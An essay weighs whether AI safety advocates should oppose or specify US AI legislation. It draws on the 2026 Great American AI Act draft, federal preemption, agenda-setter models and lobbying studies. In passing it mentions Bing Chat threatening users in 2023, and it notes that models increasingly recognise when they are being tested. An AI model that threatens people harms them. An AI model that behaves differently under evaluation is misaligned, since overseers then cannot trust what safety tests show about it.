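# Whether AI safety advocates should critique regulatory proposals or specify acceptable rules

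## What advocates are choosing between

When a legislature drafts rules for advanced AI, groups that worry about catastrophic risk (AI systems causing or enabling harm on the scale of mass casualties) can criticize the draft, write down the rules they would accept, or do some of both. They have faced this choice repeatedly since 2024, in California and other US states and in Congress, and people who agree about the danger often disagree about how to respond.

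On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. Legislators use a discussion draft to collect objections before they formally introduce a bill, and *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) asked for comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public". According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the sponsors gave no date for the formal bill, so safety groups could not know how long they had to respond. The sponsors introduced a reworked version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

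Much of what mattered to such a group was in a few provisions on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, and legislators usually identify these companies by their revenue and the amount of computation used to train a model. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the June thresholds as 10^26 operations (the total arithmetic steps in a training run) and $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not a firm that only uses AI or trains smaller models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft required large frontier developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, hire a licensed outside auditor twice a year, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours,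 and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

Safety groups answered the same day. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override of state law a "generational mistake"; his group had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the text came out. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He opposed the override all the same, on the principle that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Carson and Steinhauser were both objecting, but Steinhauser's principle is also a test that a rewritten bill could pass or fail. (It is a loose test. He did not say how to weigh a new audit requirement against a lost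 state law.)

### Critique and specification

Critique means publicly arguing that a proposed rule is inadequate or harmful, in order to stop or change it. Specification means stating the rules an advocate would accept, in anything from a short list of conditions to full statutory text.

The strongest form of critique is blocking, where the advocate wants no version of the bill to pass. A recent example comes from the other side of the AI safety debate. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

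Fault-finding is milder and often less informative. On the day the June draft came out, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House members co-chaired by Rep. Josh Gottheimer, said in a *STATEMENT* (2026) that it did "not support the discussion draft as it currently stands". The last four words left open the possibility that it would support a better draft. But the commission did not name any clause, and Obernolte and Trahan could not have told from the statement which changes would win its support.

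An advocate who proposes amendments has to identify the text they want changed. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures. A sponsor can act on that by deleting or narrowing the freeze. Critique of this kind overlaps with specification, since anyone who says what to change also says something about the rule they would accept.

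Specification varies even more in length and ambition. Minimum conditions, often called red lines, can fit on a page. They differ from a wish list in that the advocate will not support a bill that lacks any of them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, that calls for mandatory incident reporting, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules. These are positive demands, so the roadmap counts as specification, but they are minimum conditions only if the group would refuse to support a bill that, for example, met the first two and left out liability.

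A model bill is complete statutory text that an outside group writes for a legislator to introduce. Its drafters have to settle definitions, thresholds, penalties and the treatment of state law, which a list of principles can leave open.

An ideal regime is the set of rules an advocate would enact if free to choose. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act resembles one, although she is a legislator rather than an outside advocate. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to do business, high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and boards would include labor and public-interest representatives. An ambitious regime can still be imprecise. Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) that the framework does not define "AI company". If an outside group publishes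 only an ideal regime, bill sponsors also cannot tell how much of it is negotiable.

A conditional pause halts development only when a developer or a model fails a stated test, and it specifies what ends the halt. Proposals called pauses often lack one of these two parts. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As described there, the pause has an end point but does not depend on anyone failing a test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is closer to a conditional pause, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

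### Formal positions on a bill

A group that wants its view to count in a legislature usually has to compress it into one of four positions.

| Position | If the text stays as it is | If the sponsors make the named changes |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The group backs the bill | The group has made its support conditional on none |
| Support if amended | The group withholds its backing | The group backs the bill |
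| Oppose unless amended | The group fights the bill | The group drops its opposition, and may stay neutral |
| Oppose | The group fights the bill | The group has offered no changes that would satisfy it |

"Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" can rest on the same list of changes. A sponsor who makes the changes gains an ally in the first case and perhaps only loses an opponent in the second. A sponsor who refuses goes without the group's support in the first case and faces its opposition in the second. Either position requires some specification, because a promise to change position is of little use to a sponsor who doesn't know which amendments the group wants.

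Real statements don't fit the table neatly. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that it generally supported the June draft but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime", which is close to "support if amended". Steinhauser's position was close to "oppose unless amended", but he did not promise to drop his opposition if the override was removed. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, later supported the reworked bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

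These responses pulled the sponsors in opposite directions. NetChoice wanted lighter audits. The safety groups wanted to keep state law, as did the AFL-CIO, the union federation, out of concern for working people. Rep. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A sponsor who only counted objections would have learned that the draft was unpopular, but very little about how to fix it.

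### Preemption

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt that law, in which case developers could have ignored the requirement for three years.

Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Under a floor, the federal law would displace a state rule that allows 30 days but not one that requires a report within 5. If the federal law also sets a ceiling, it displaces both state rules. Carson had this in mind when he complained that the June draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling".

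Reporting deadlines are easy to rank, but it is harder to say whether a state law with fewer audits and better protection for whistleblowers is stronger or weaker than its federal counterpart. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Other designs avoid the ranking. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The June draft instead separated development from use, and left states free to regulate the use and deployment of AI. Critics answered that development matters most for safety, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

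Industry argues for preemption on the grounds that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that Congress could get consistency by finding the strongest state protections and matching them.

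A weak federal law can set safety advocates back if it preempts state law, because developers can end up with fewer duties than they had before it passed. Without preemption, the law adds its few duties to whatever the states already require.

### Who the advocates are

Some advocates mainly want transparency and audits, so that outsiders can see what companies are doing. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

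Others want binding government standards, with a public body deciding what is safe enough. Jayapal's proposal to require approval before release takes this approach. ARI at least partly shares this view. It objected that the FRONTIER Act lets a developer do its own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk model, even though the developer has a strong incentive to release it.

Other advocates want development to stop. In the first week of December 2026, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, says a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

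The June draft looks different from each of these places. Someone who wants audits sees outside auditors, twice a year, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. That is a large part of the programme, and the freeze on state law is a clause to bargain over. (Even so, Purser had concerns about the June draft, and her warm words in a statement on Capitol Releases were for the version with narrower preemption.)

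Each company would write its own safety plan and auditors would assess whether it was adequate, but the standards from the responsible federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be voluntary. Someone who wants binding standards would see this as the states giving up their power to write binding rules and getting no binding federal standard in return.

Someone who wants a halt sees the draft as a scheme for supervising an activity that should not be going on, and stricter audits do little to change that. Whether the bill passes may still matter a good deal. A federal office that already collects audits and incident reports could help enforce a later halt, but passing the bill could also persuade Congress that it had dealt with the problem. People who want a halt can therefore disagree about whether to support the bill.

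### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but states have filled part of the gap. California (with SB 53) and New York have laws on frontier AI safety, and Illinois passed a bill shortly before the June draft, as FPF noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Colorado loosened its rules in May 2026, replacing its broader AI Act of 2024 with a law based on notices, which in EPIC's view removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

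Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far produced no statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety auditors.

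Several federal proposals now compete. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would stay in force. Others include the Sanders–Casar bill and Jayapal's charters. Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing more capable AI systems) until federal safeguards exist, and Rep. Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. On 19 November a bipartisan trio released another proposal, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

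When a new Congress takes over in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, will still be president. AP found no consensus among lawmakers on preemption or on which ideas could reach a final bill. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, so groups that spent 2026 reacting to one draft may soon have to respond to several at once.

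Most of the evidence on how these choices turn out is American. Many of the leading frontier developers are based in the United States. Congress has yet to settle the main federal law, so drafts and objections keep appearing in public, where anyone can compare versions. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so advocates there argue mostly about how to apply and revise it. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute and has produced little draft text on which to test either approach.

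## Whether a weak rule is better than no rule

Opposing a bill makes sense only if the advocate prefers what would follow its defeat. For a federal AI bill in December 2026, that includes the frontier AI laws in California and New York, whatever other states pass next, and some chance of a better federal bill. People who call a bill weak are often comparing it with their ideal regime instead.

### What the drafter gains

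Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled votes in which one party writes the proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. They had local spending in mind. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law has fixed in advance. Where that level is zero, voters who want a modest budget will approve a large one, because the alternative is no budget at all. In Oregon the fallback level depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 figure would have the larger budgets sixty years later, other things equal. (They were still developing the test when they published.)

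The same reasoning applies to a legislature that has to vote a bill up or down. As an illustration, suppose AI rules lie on a line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules anyone proposes), with current law at 1. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides the outcome, prefers 4, and a safety advocate wants 9. The legislator likes a bill less the further it is from 4. Current law is 3 steps away, so she will accept anything up to 7, which is also 3 steps away.

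An advocate who writes the bill can therefore get 7. A company that wants 2 and writes the bill can get 2, because the legislator prefers even that to current law. Her views are the same in both cases, so the 5-point difference comes entirely from who wrote the bill.

If she could amend freely, she would change either offer to 4. The drafter's advantage depends on rivals finding it hard to propose alternatives, and Romer and Rosenthal accepted that proposing them may be easier in a legislature than in a referendum. They also left out vote trading, coalitions and repeated votes. The model fits Congress loosely. Sponsors and committee chairs have much control over the text, while outside advocates have none unless a sponsor adopts their language.

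The model does explain why some criticism of weak bills fails to persuade. A legislator offered 2 is choosing between 2 and 1, because if the bill fails, the law stays at 1 until someone makes another offer. Telling her that 2 is far below 9 gives her no reason to vote no.

### When opposing a weak bill pays

Suppose an advocate values a weak bill at 3, a better bill later at 5, and no bill at all at 1. (These numbers are also illustrative, and they measure value to the advocate instead of strictness.) If the weak bill passes, the advocate gets 3. If it fails and a better bill follows with probability p, the advocate gets 1 + 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is greater than one half.

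If the bill also preempts future state laws that would have been worth 1.5, passing it is worth only 1.5, and opposing it is the better choice once p exceeds one eighth. Someone who thinks a better bill has a one-in-four chance should accept the bill without preemption but oppose it with preemption, even if the duties on developers are identical.

In general, opposing the bill is the better choice when p is greater than (bill − failure) / (later bill − failure), where each term is the value of that outcome to the advocate. Other changes to the original example also move this threshold.

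| Change to the original example | Chance of a better bill above which opposing pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 1/2 |
| The bill blocks state laws worth 1.5 | 1/8 |
| The better bill comes late and is worth only 4 | 2/3 |
| The weak law leaves a one-in-four chance that the better bill follows anyway | 5/8 |
| The bill does harm and is worth less than 1 | Opposing pays at any chance |

The original example assumes that passing the weak bill rules out the better one. If the weak law doesn't change the chance of passing a better bill, the advocate should accept it and keep pressing for the better one. So an opponent of the weak law has to show that it would make a better one much less likely, block other useful laws, or do harm itself. Most of the dispute over weak rules is about whether they have any of these effects.

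Opposition also has drawbacks, such as staff time and lost goodwill, and one group seldom decides whether a bill passes. If a group's opposition raises the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points, a loss of 0.1 from these drawbacks raises the original threshold from one half to three quarters.

### The case for taking partial rules

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, defended New York's RAISE Act while it awaited the governor's signature. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, was puzzled that writers who agreed with him about catastrophic risk kept opposing the bills that addressed it. RAISE would require developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

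Kevin Frazier, one of the writers Salib had in mind, thought the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He also thought that the attorney general would lack resources, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib replied that objections like these easily become objections to any law. Every law has some vague terms, and every regulator has limited staff. An objection that applies to every law can't help anyone choose between this law and the alternative.

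In Salib's view, anyone who rejects such a bill to wait for federal action has to say what a better law would contain and give some reason to expect it from Congress. Legislators need both to judge whether the later law is valuable and likely enough to justify giving up the bill they have.

Salib thought the probability was very low, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules. He also thought waiting to preempt the states had little downside, since one state law can't create a patchwork, other states might copy it, and Congress could still step in if bad laws multiplied.

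Events since then have mostly supported him. New York enacted its law, and eighteen months after his essay Congress has passed no frontier safety statute. But when he wrote, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic risk. California and New York now do, so a weak federal bill has to beat a higher baseline than RAISE did. Supporters of a weak federal law that overrides state laws also can't claim his argument, since he opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress.

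Partial rules might also produce the evidence for fuller ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper argues that ignorance about AI risk can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing information. It lists 15 goals for process rules, nine of which only require developers to document something, such as risk assessments, computing use or shutdown procedures.

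Companies have reasons not to volunteer this information. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court may later read the document. Under a legal duty to document dangers, companies could not follow that advice. If courts can also compare developers' records, a careless developer's own records could be used against it.

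Industry might object that disclosure is a slippery slope to heavier regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* answers that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers that they were needed. For a safety advocate, that possibility is much of the reason to support disclosure. But it depends on someone reading the documents and having the power to act on them, and a disclosure law that also preempts state law takes away some of that power.

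### The case against weak rules

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that weak regulation can be as harmful as none. All three work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for public control over the AI industry. They were responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called in the *New York Times* for regulation. They feared a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from going further. Companies could then carry on as before, citing the law as proof that the government was overseeing them.

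They cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew to ban its use in policing, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that relied on optional audits and consultation. Many advocates had wanted an outright ban. The episode shows that companies will back a mild rule when they face a strict one. It is weaker evidence that the mild rule did any harm, because nobody knows whether Washington would otherwise have passed a ban.

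Brennan and colleagues call for bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and during deployment, limits on the data companies can collect and reuse, and stronger antitrust enforcement. That meets the first half of Salib's demand, but they don't say how likely Congress is to pass any of these measures.

The two essays appeared a week apart and disagree less than their titles suggest. Salib opposes preempting the states, and Brennan and colleagues call disclosure rules necessary and urgent. Their argument is strongest against a federal disclosure law that overrides stricter state rules, but opposing such a law is easy to justify anyway. To oppose a state disclosure law that preempts nothing, they would have to rely on the claim that weak laws reduce demand for strong ones.

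### How a rule can lower safety

A rule can also do harm directly by diverting effort from more important work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case through short stories. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's unexplored capabilities, but her manager orders her to fix a minor fault in face recognition because an outdated rule bars release until she does. In another, a regulator approves computing time for large laboratories and defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms, but rejects a small project on interpretability (research into how models work internally). In a third, licensing rules shut down open-source developers, and their business goes to a few large companies.

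These stories are meant as archetypes of harms expected mainly from heavy regulation. A requirement to publish a safety plan is unlikely to shut down open-source development. It could still tie up good safety researchers in paperwork, but we can't tell from a story how often that would happen or whether it would outweigh the benefits.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) give a more exact mechanism in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI system with safety level a, then a specialist company adapts it for a particular use and can raise its safety to b. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share, and each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, with an equal split, the generalist earns b/2 − a² and the specialist earns b/2 − (b − a)².

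Without regulation, each company adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the generalist. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The generalist's earnings rise to 0.245, the specialist's fall to about 0.005, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. (Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split in their own worked case, and safety falls by the same amount.)

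A drop of 0.01 is tiny, but with an equal split the paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and that a floor near the bottom of that range lowers it by about a quarter. The generalist ignores a floor below 0.375. A floor at or above 0.50, the level the companies would have reached without a rule, can't lower safety.

Floors on both companies have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome from the start, but the generalist couldn't rely on the specialist, which does best by adding its usual 0.25 even after the generalist has spent more. The law requires the specialist to add more than that.

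These results hold for any revenue split that leaves both companies a share, provided costs take the form described. Laufer and colleagues also ran simulations in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale, that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance, and that customers pay more for safer products. The last assumption is doubtful for catastrophic risk, since much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

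The paper's backfiring result concerns weak safety floors imposed only on specialists, so it doesn't count against weak AI laws in general, though the title might suggest it does. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on large developers, who are the generalists in the model. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a floor on the generalist alone raised safety slightly. A duty to publish a plan isn't a safety floor, so the model is little help in judging whether disclosure laws work.

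The result is more relevant to proposals that regulate the uses of AI but not its development. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have limited states to roughly that kind of regulation for three years, though it also put federal duties on developers. Even under such proposals, the mechanism works only when the developer and the specialist are separate companies, because a developer that sells its own chatbot has no specialist to pass the safety costs to.

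### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

Michael Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), he asks what lighter rules are worth in the meantime. They might get politicians used to regulating AI, but they might also cause regulation fatigue, where politicians feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

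He found that some weak laws were followed by strong ones and others were not. When a strong law did follow, he couldn't tell whether the weak law had helped cause it or whether changing attitudes had produced both. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The evidence was mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. Even a clear result would have applied to individuals answering requests, which is quite different from a legislature returning to a subject.

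With the general question open, Dickens's assessment of particular policies is more useful.

| Rule | How it might help | Dickens's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slow development abroad and ease competitive pressure | US companies mostly feel pressure from each other |
| A public standards body | Spread good practice and settle who would oversee companies later | None stated |
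| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inform policymakers and give later shutdown rules something to act on | Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test |
| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders press companies to improve | Most frontier companies already publish them, and they are inadequate |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Tell governments who is training large models | Unclear what notice achieves by itself |
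| Whistleblower protection | Bring dangerous conduct to light | Small effect on extinction risk |
| Incident reporting | Show policymakers alarming failures | The first serious incident may come too late |
| Security against model theft | Stop rivals from copying the leading models | Rules strict enough to work might not count as weak |

Dickens regards export controls as beneficial, with almost no downside. One reader replied that they damage the prospects for international cooperation on AI, which a global ban would need.

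Several of the rules in the table matter mainly for what they make possible later. For instance, a government can't enforce a halt without knowing who is able to train advanced models. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good but strong ones are much better, so he would put extra effort into the strong ones. He sees little conflict between this and endorsing bills such as SB 53 and RAISE, because a statement of support takes an organisation almost no effort and neither bill was displacing a stronger one. A long campaign for a weak bill is harder to justify on this view because it uses up staff time.

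Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, worked out when a partial reform gets in the way of a fuller one. They extended the agenda-setter model to two rounds, so that a law passed in the first becomes the status quo in the second. Suppose again that current law is at 1 and the pivotal legislator prefers 4. If a weak law at 3 passes now, it is only 1 away from what she wants, so a later drafter can get no more than 5 from her. Without the weak law, the drafter could have got 7. This form of regulation fatigue can occur even when nobody is confused or tired. But if the pivotal legislator has come to prefer 6 by the second round, the weak law doesn't hurt the advocate, because the legislator would accept 9 with or without it.

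The answer changes again if the next drafter and the next pivotal legislator want to move the law in opposite directions. Neither can then change it without the other's agreement, so the weak law stays in force and a reformer is better off having accepted it. Reformers sometimes reject a weak reform because they expect it to make further change harder. In 1969 left-wing members of Britain's Labour Party helped to defeat a plan to weaken the House of Lords, partly because they feared that a reformed chamber would be harder to abolish. Forty years later an American climate coalition opposed a bill to cap carbon emissions, worried that the public would think the problem solved. Buisseret and Bernhardt use these cases to show that political actors reason this way, but the cases don't establish whether that reasoning was correct.

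US safety advocates will soon face a version of this choice. In 2027 and 2028 Democratic majorities in Congress will write bills that President Trump can veto, so any AI law that passes is likely to be modest. An advocate who expects deadlock to continue after the 2028 election should lean towards accepting such a law, provided it leaves state laws in place. One who expects the next president and Congress to favour stricter rules has more reason to wait. But waiting would mean at least two more years without federal rules, and Salib points out that language models went from curiosities to elite programmers in four years.

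## Opposing a bill without offering another

A group that only opposes a bill can skip most of the hard work of lawmaking. It doesn't have to pick a revenue threshold or decide who licenses auditors, and it can work with allies who would decide differently. It also has many chances to stop the bill. In the US, a congressional committee can decline to take a bill up, either chamber can vote it down, senators can filibuster it (so that supporters need 60 of 100 votes), and the president can veto it.

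Supporters have to get past every one of these obstacles. If a bill faced six stages and had an independent 80% chance of surviving each, it would have about a 26% chance of becoming law. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage to 40% would reduce its overall chance to 13%, while supporters who made one stage a certainty would raise it only to 33%.

### Who wins lobbying fights

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) measured how often the defenders of existing policy win. They drew lobbyists at random from disclosure filings, with more active organisations more likely to be selected, and asked each lobbyist to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to the rates that Medicaid pays clinical social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999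 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten of the 98 issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four. Opponents of change nearly always formed a single side, but on 22 of the issues the people who wanted change split into camps that worked against each other.

Most proposals fail, but many fail because nobody in government pays attention to them, so a proposal's failure doesn't show that its opponents caused it. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that groups defending current policy often don't need to mobilise.

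A better test is whether opponents do better when they have more resources. Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources, such as money, lobbyists and members, with those of its rivals. For defenders of current policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the estimated chance of keeping that policy for two years from 76% to 94%. For people seeking change, the same move raised the estimated chance of getting some of it from 17% to 32%. The gains are similar, at 18 and 15 points, so defenders win more often mainly because their chances are already much higher at the 20th percentile.

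After reviewing the literature for *Informational Lobbying*, Lerner (2020) was 70% confident that a dollar spent lobbying against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent lobbying for one. His sources include a 2011 study by the political scientist Amy McKay and an analysis by Caldeira and Wright of Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Caldeira and Wright estimated that if Bork's opponents had lobbied 10% less, two fewer senators would have opposed him. A nomination is an unusual case, though, because senators can't amend it as they can a bill. Lerner knew of no controlled experiment on lobbying of this kind.

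McKay's later work is less encouraging for blockers. McKay and Webb (2018), in *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity*, went back to interviews that other researchers had held with 776 Washington lobbyists in 1983 and 1984, and checked which of 77 proposals the government had adopted. The number of lobbyists for or against a proposal had no statistically significant effect. The president's position had a large one. The estimated chance of adoption was 18% if the president opposed a proposal, 50% if he took no position and 81% if he supported it. (With 77 proposals, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of lobbying, and a head count doesn't measure skill.)

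Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern. Defenders of current policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. However, the administration pushed for change on only twelve issues.

AI safety groups' prospects depend heavily on whether they are trying to change current law or defend it. When they seek new duties for developers, the companies defend current law, and under President Trump the White House has usually supported the companies. When safety groups try to protect state AI laws from preemption, they are the ones defending current law. That gives them an advantage, but it has mattered least against the kind of opponent they face.

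### The fight over the 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the bill would have put no federal rules in their place. Its backers chose a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it.

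The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate's version of 5 June added a financial threat by tying the moratorium to $500 million in broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

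The opposition included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, adds consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and faith organisations.

These opponents were protecting different things. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The moratorium could have halted enforcement of laws on deepfakes and on AI in education in Tennessee, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's home state, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving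 vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Catastrophic risk was not prominent among these objections. Groups that cared mostly about it could still join, because the moratorium also threatened laws they wanted, and nobody had to agree on which state laws were good.

The sponsor, Sen. Ted Cruz, had to find wording that enough senators could accept. Over the last weekend of June, he and Blackburn agreed on a shorter moratorium. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that it would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew, saying that the language could still let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress shouldn't block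 state laws until it had passed federal protections.

Blackburn and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the no vote.

The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium makes it look more hopeless than it was. Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium, voted with the 99 after the deal collapsed and urged other senators to do the same. Andrews describes momentum behind the five-year version until Blackburn backed out. If she had stayed, some version might well have passed.

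Blackburn objected, but she also named two measures she wanted first, the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law. Most of those who voted with her did not need to name any measures.

### What the vote did not prevent

On 20 November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Four days later, Bullock wrote that nobody had yet published the text. This attempt produced no preemption statute either. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

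An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. But the order didn't need a vote in Congress, where the coalition had shown it could win. A state has to pay to defend a challenged law, and legislators elsewhere may hesitate to copy it.

People also tend to try again after a defeat. On 87 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, lobbying continued after the first two years. But Lerner mentions Kang's finding that policies that fail in one Congress have poor chances in later ones. Preemption may be an exception, given how much the administration wants it.

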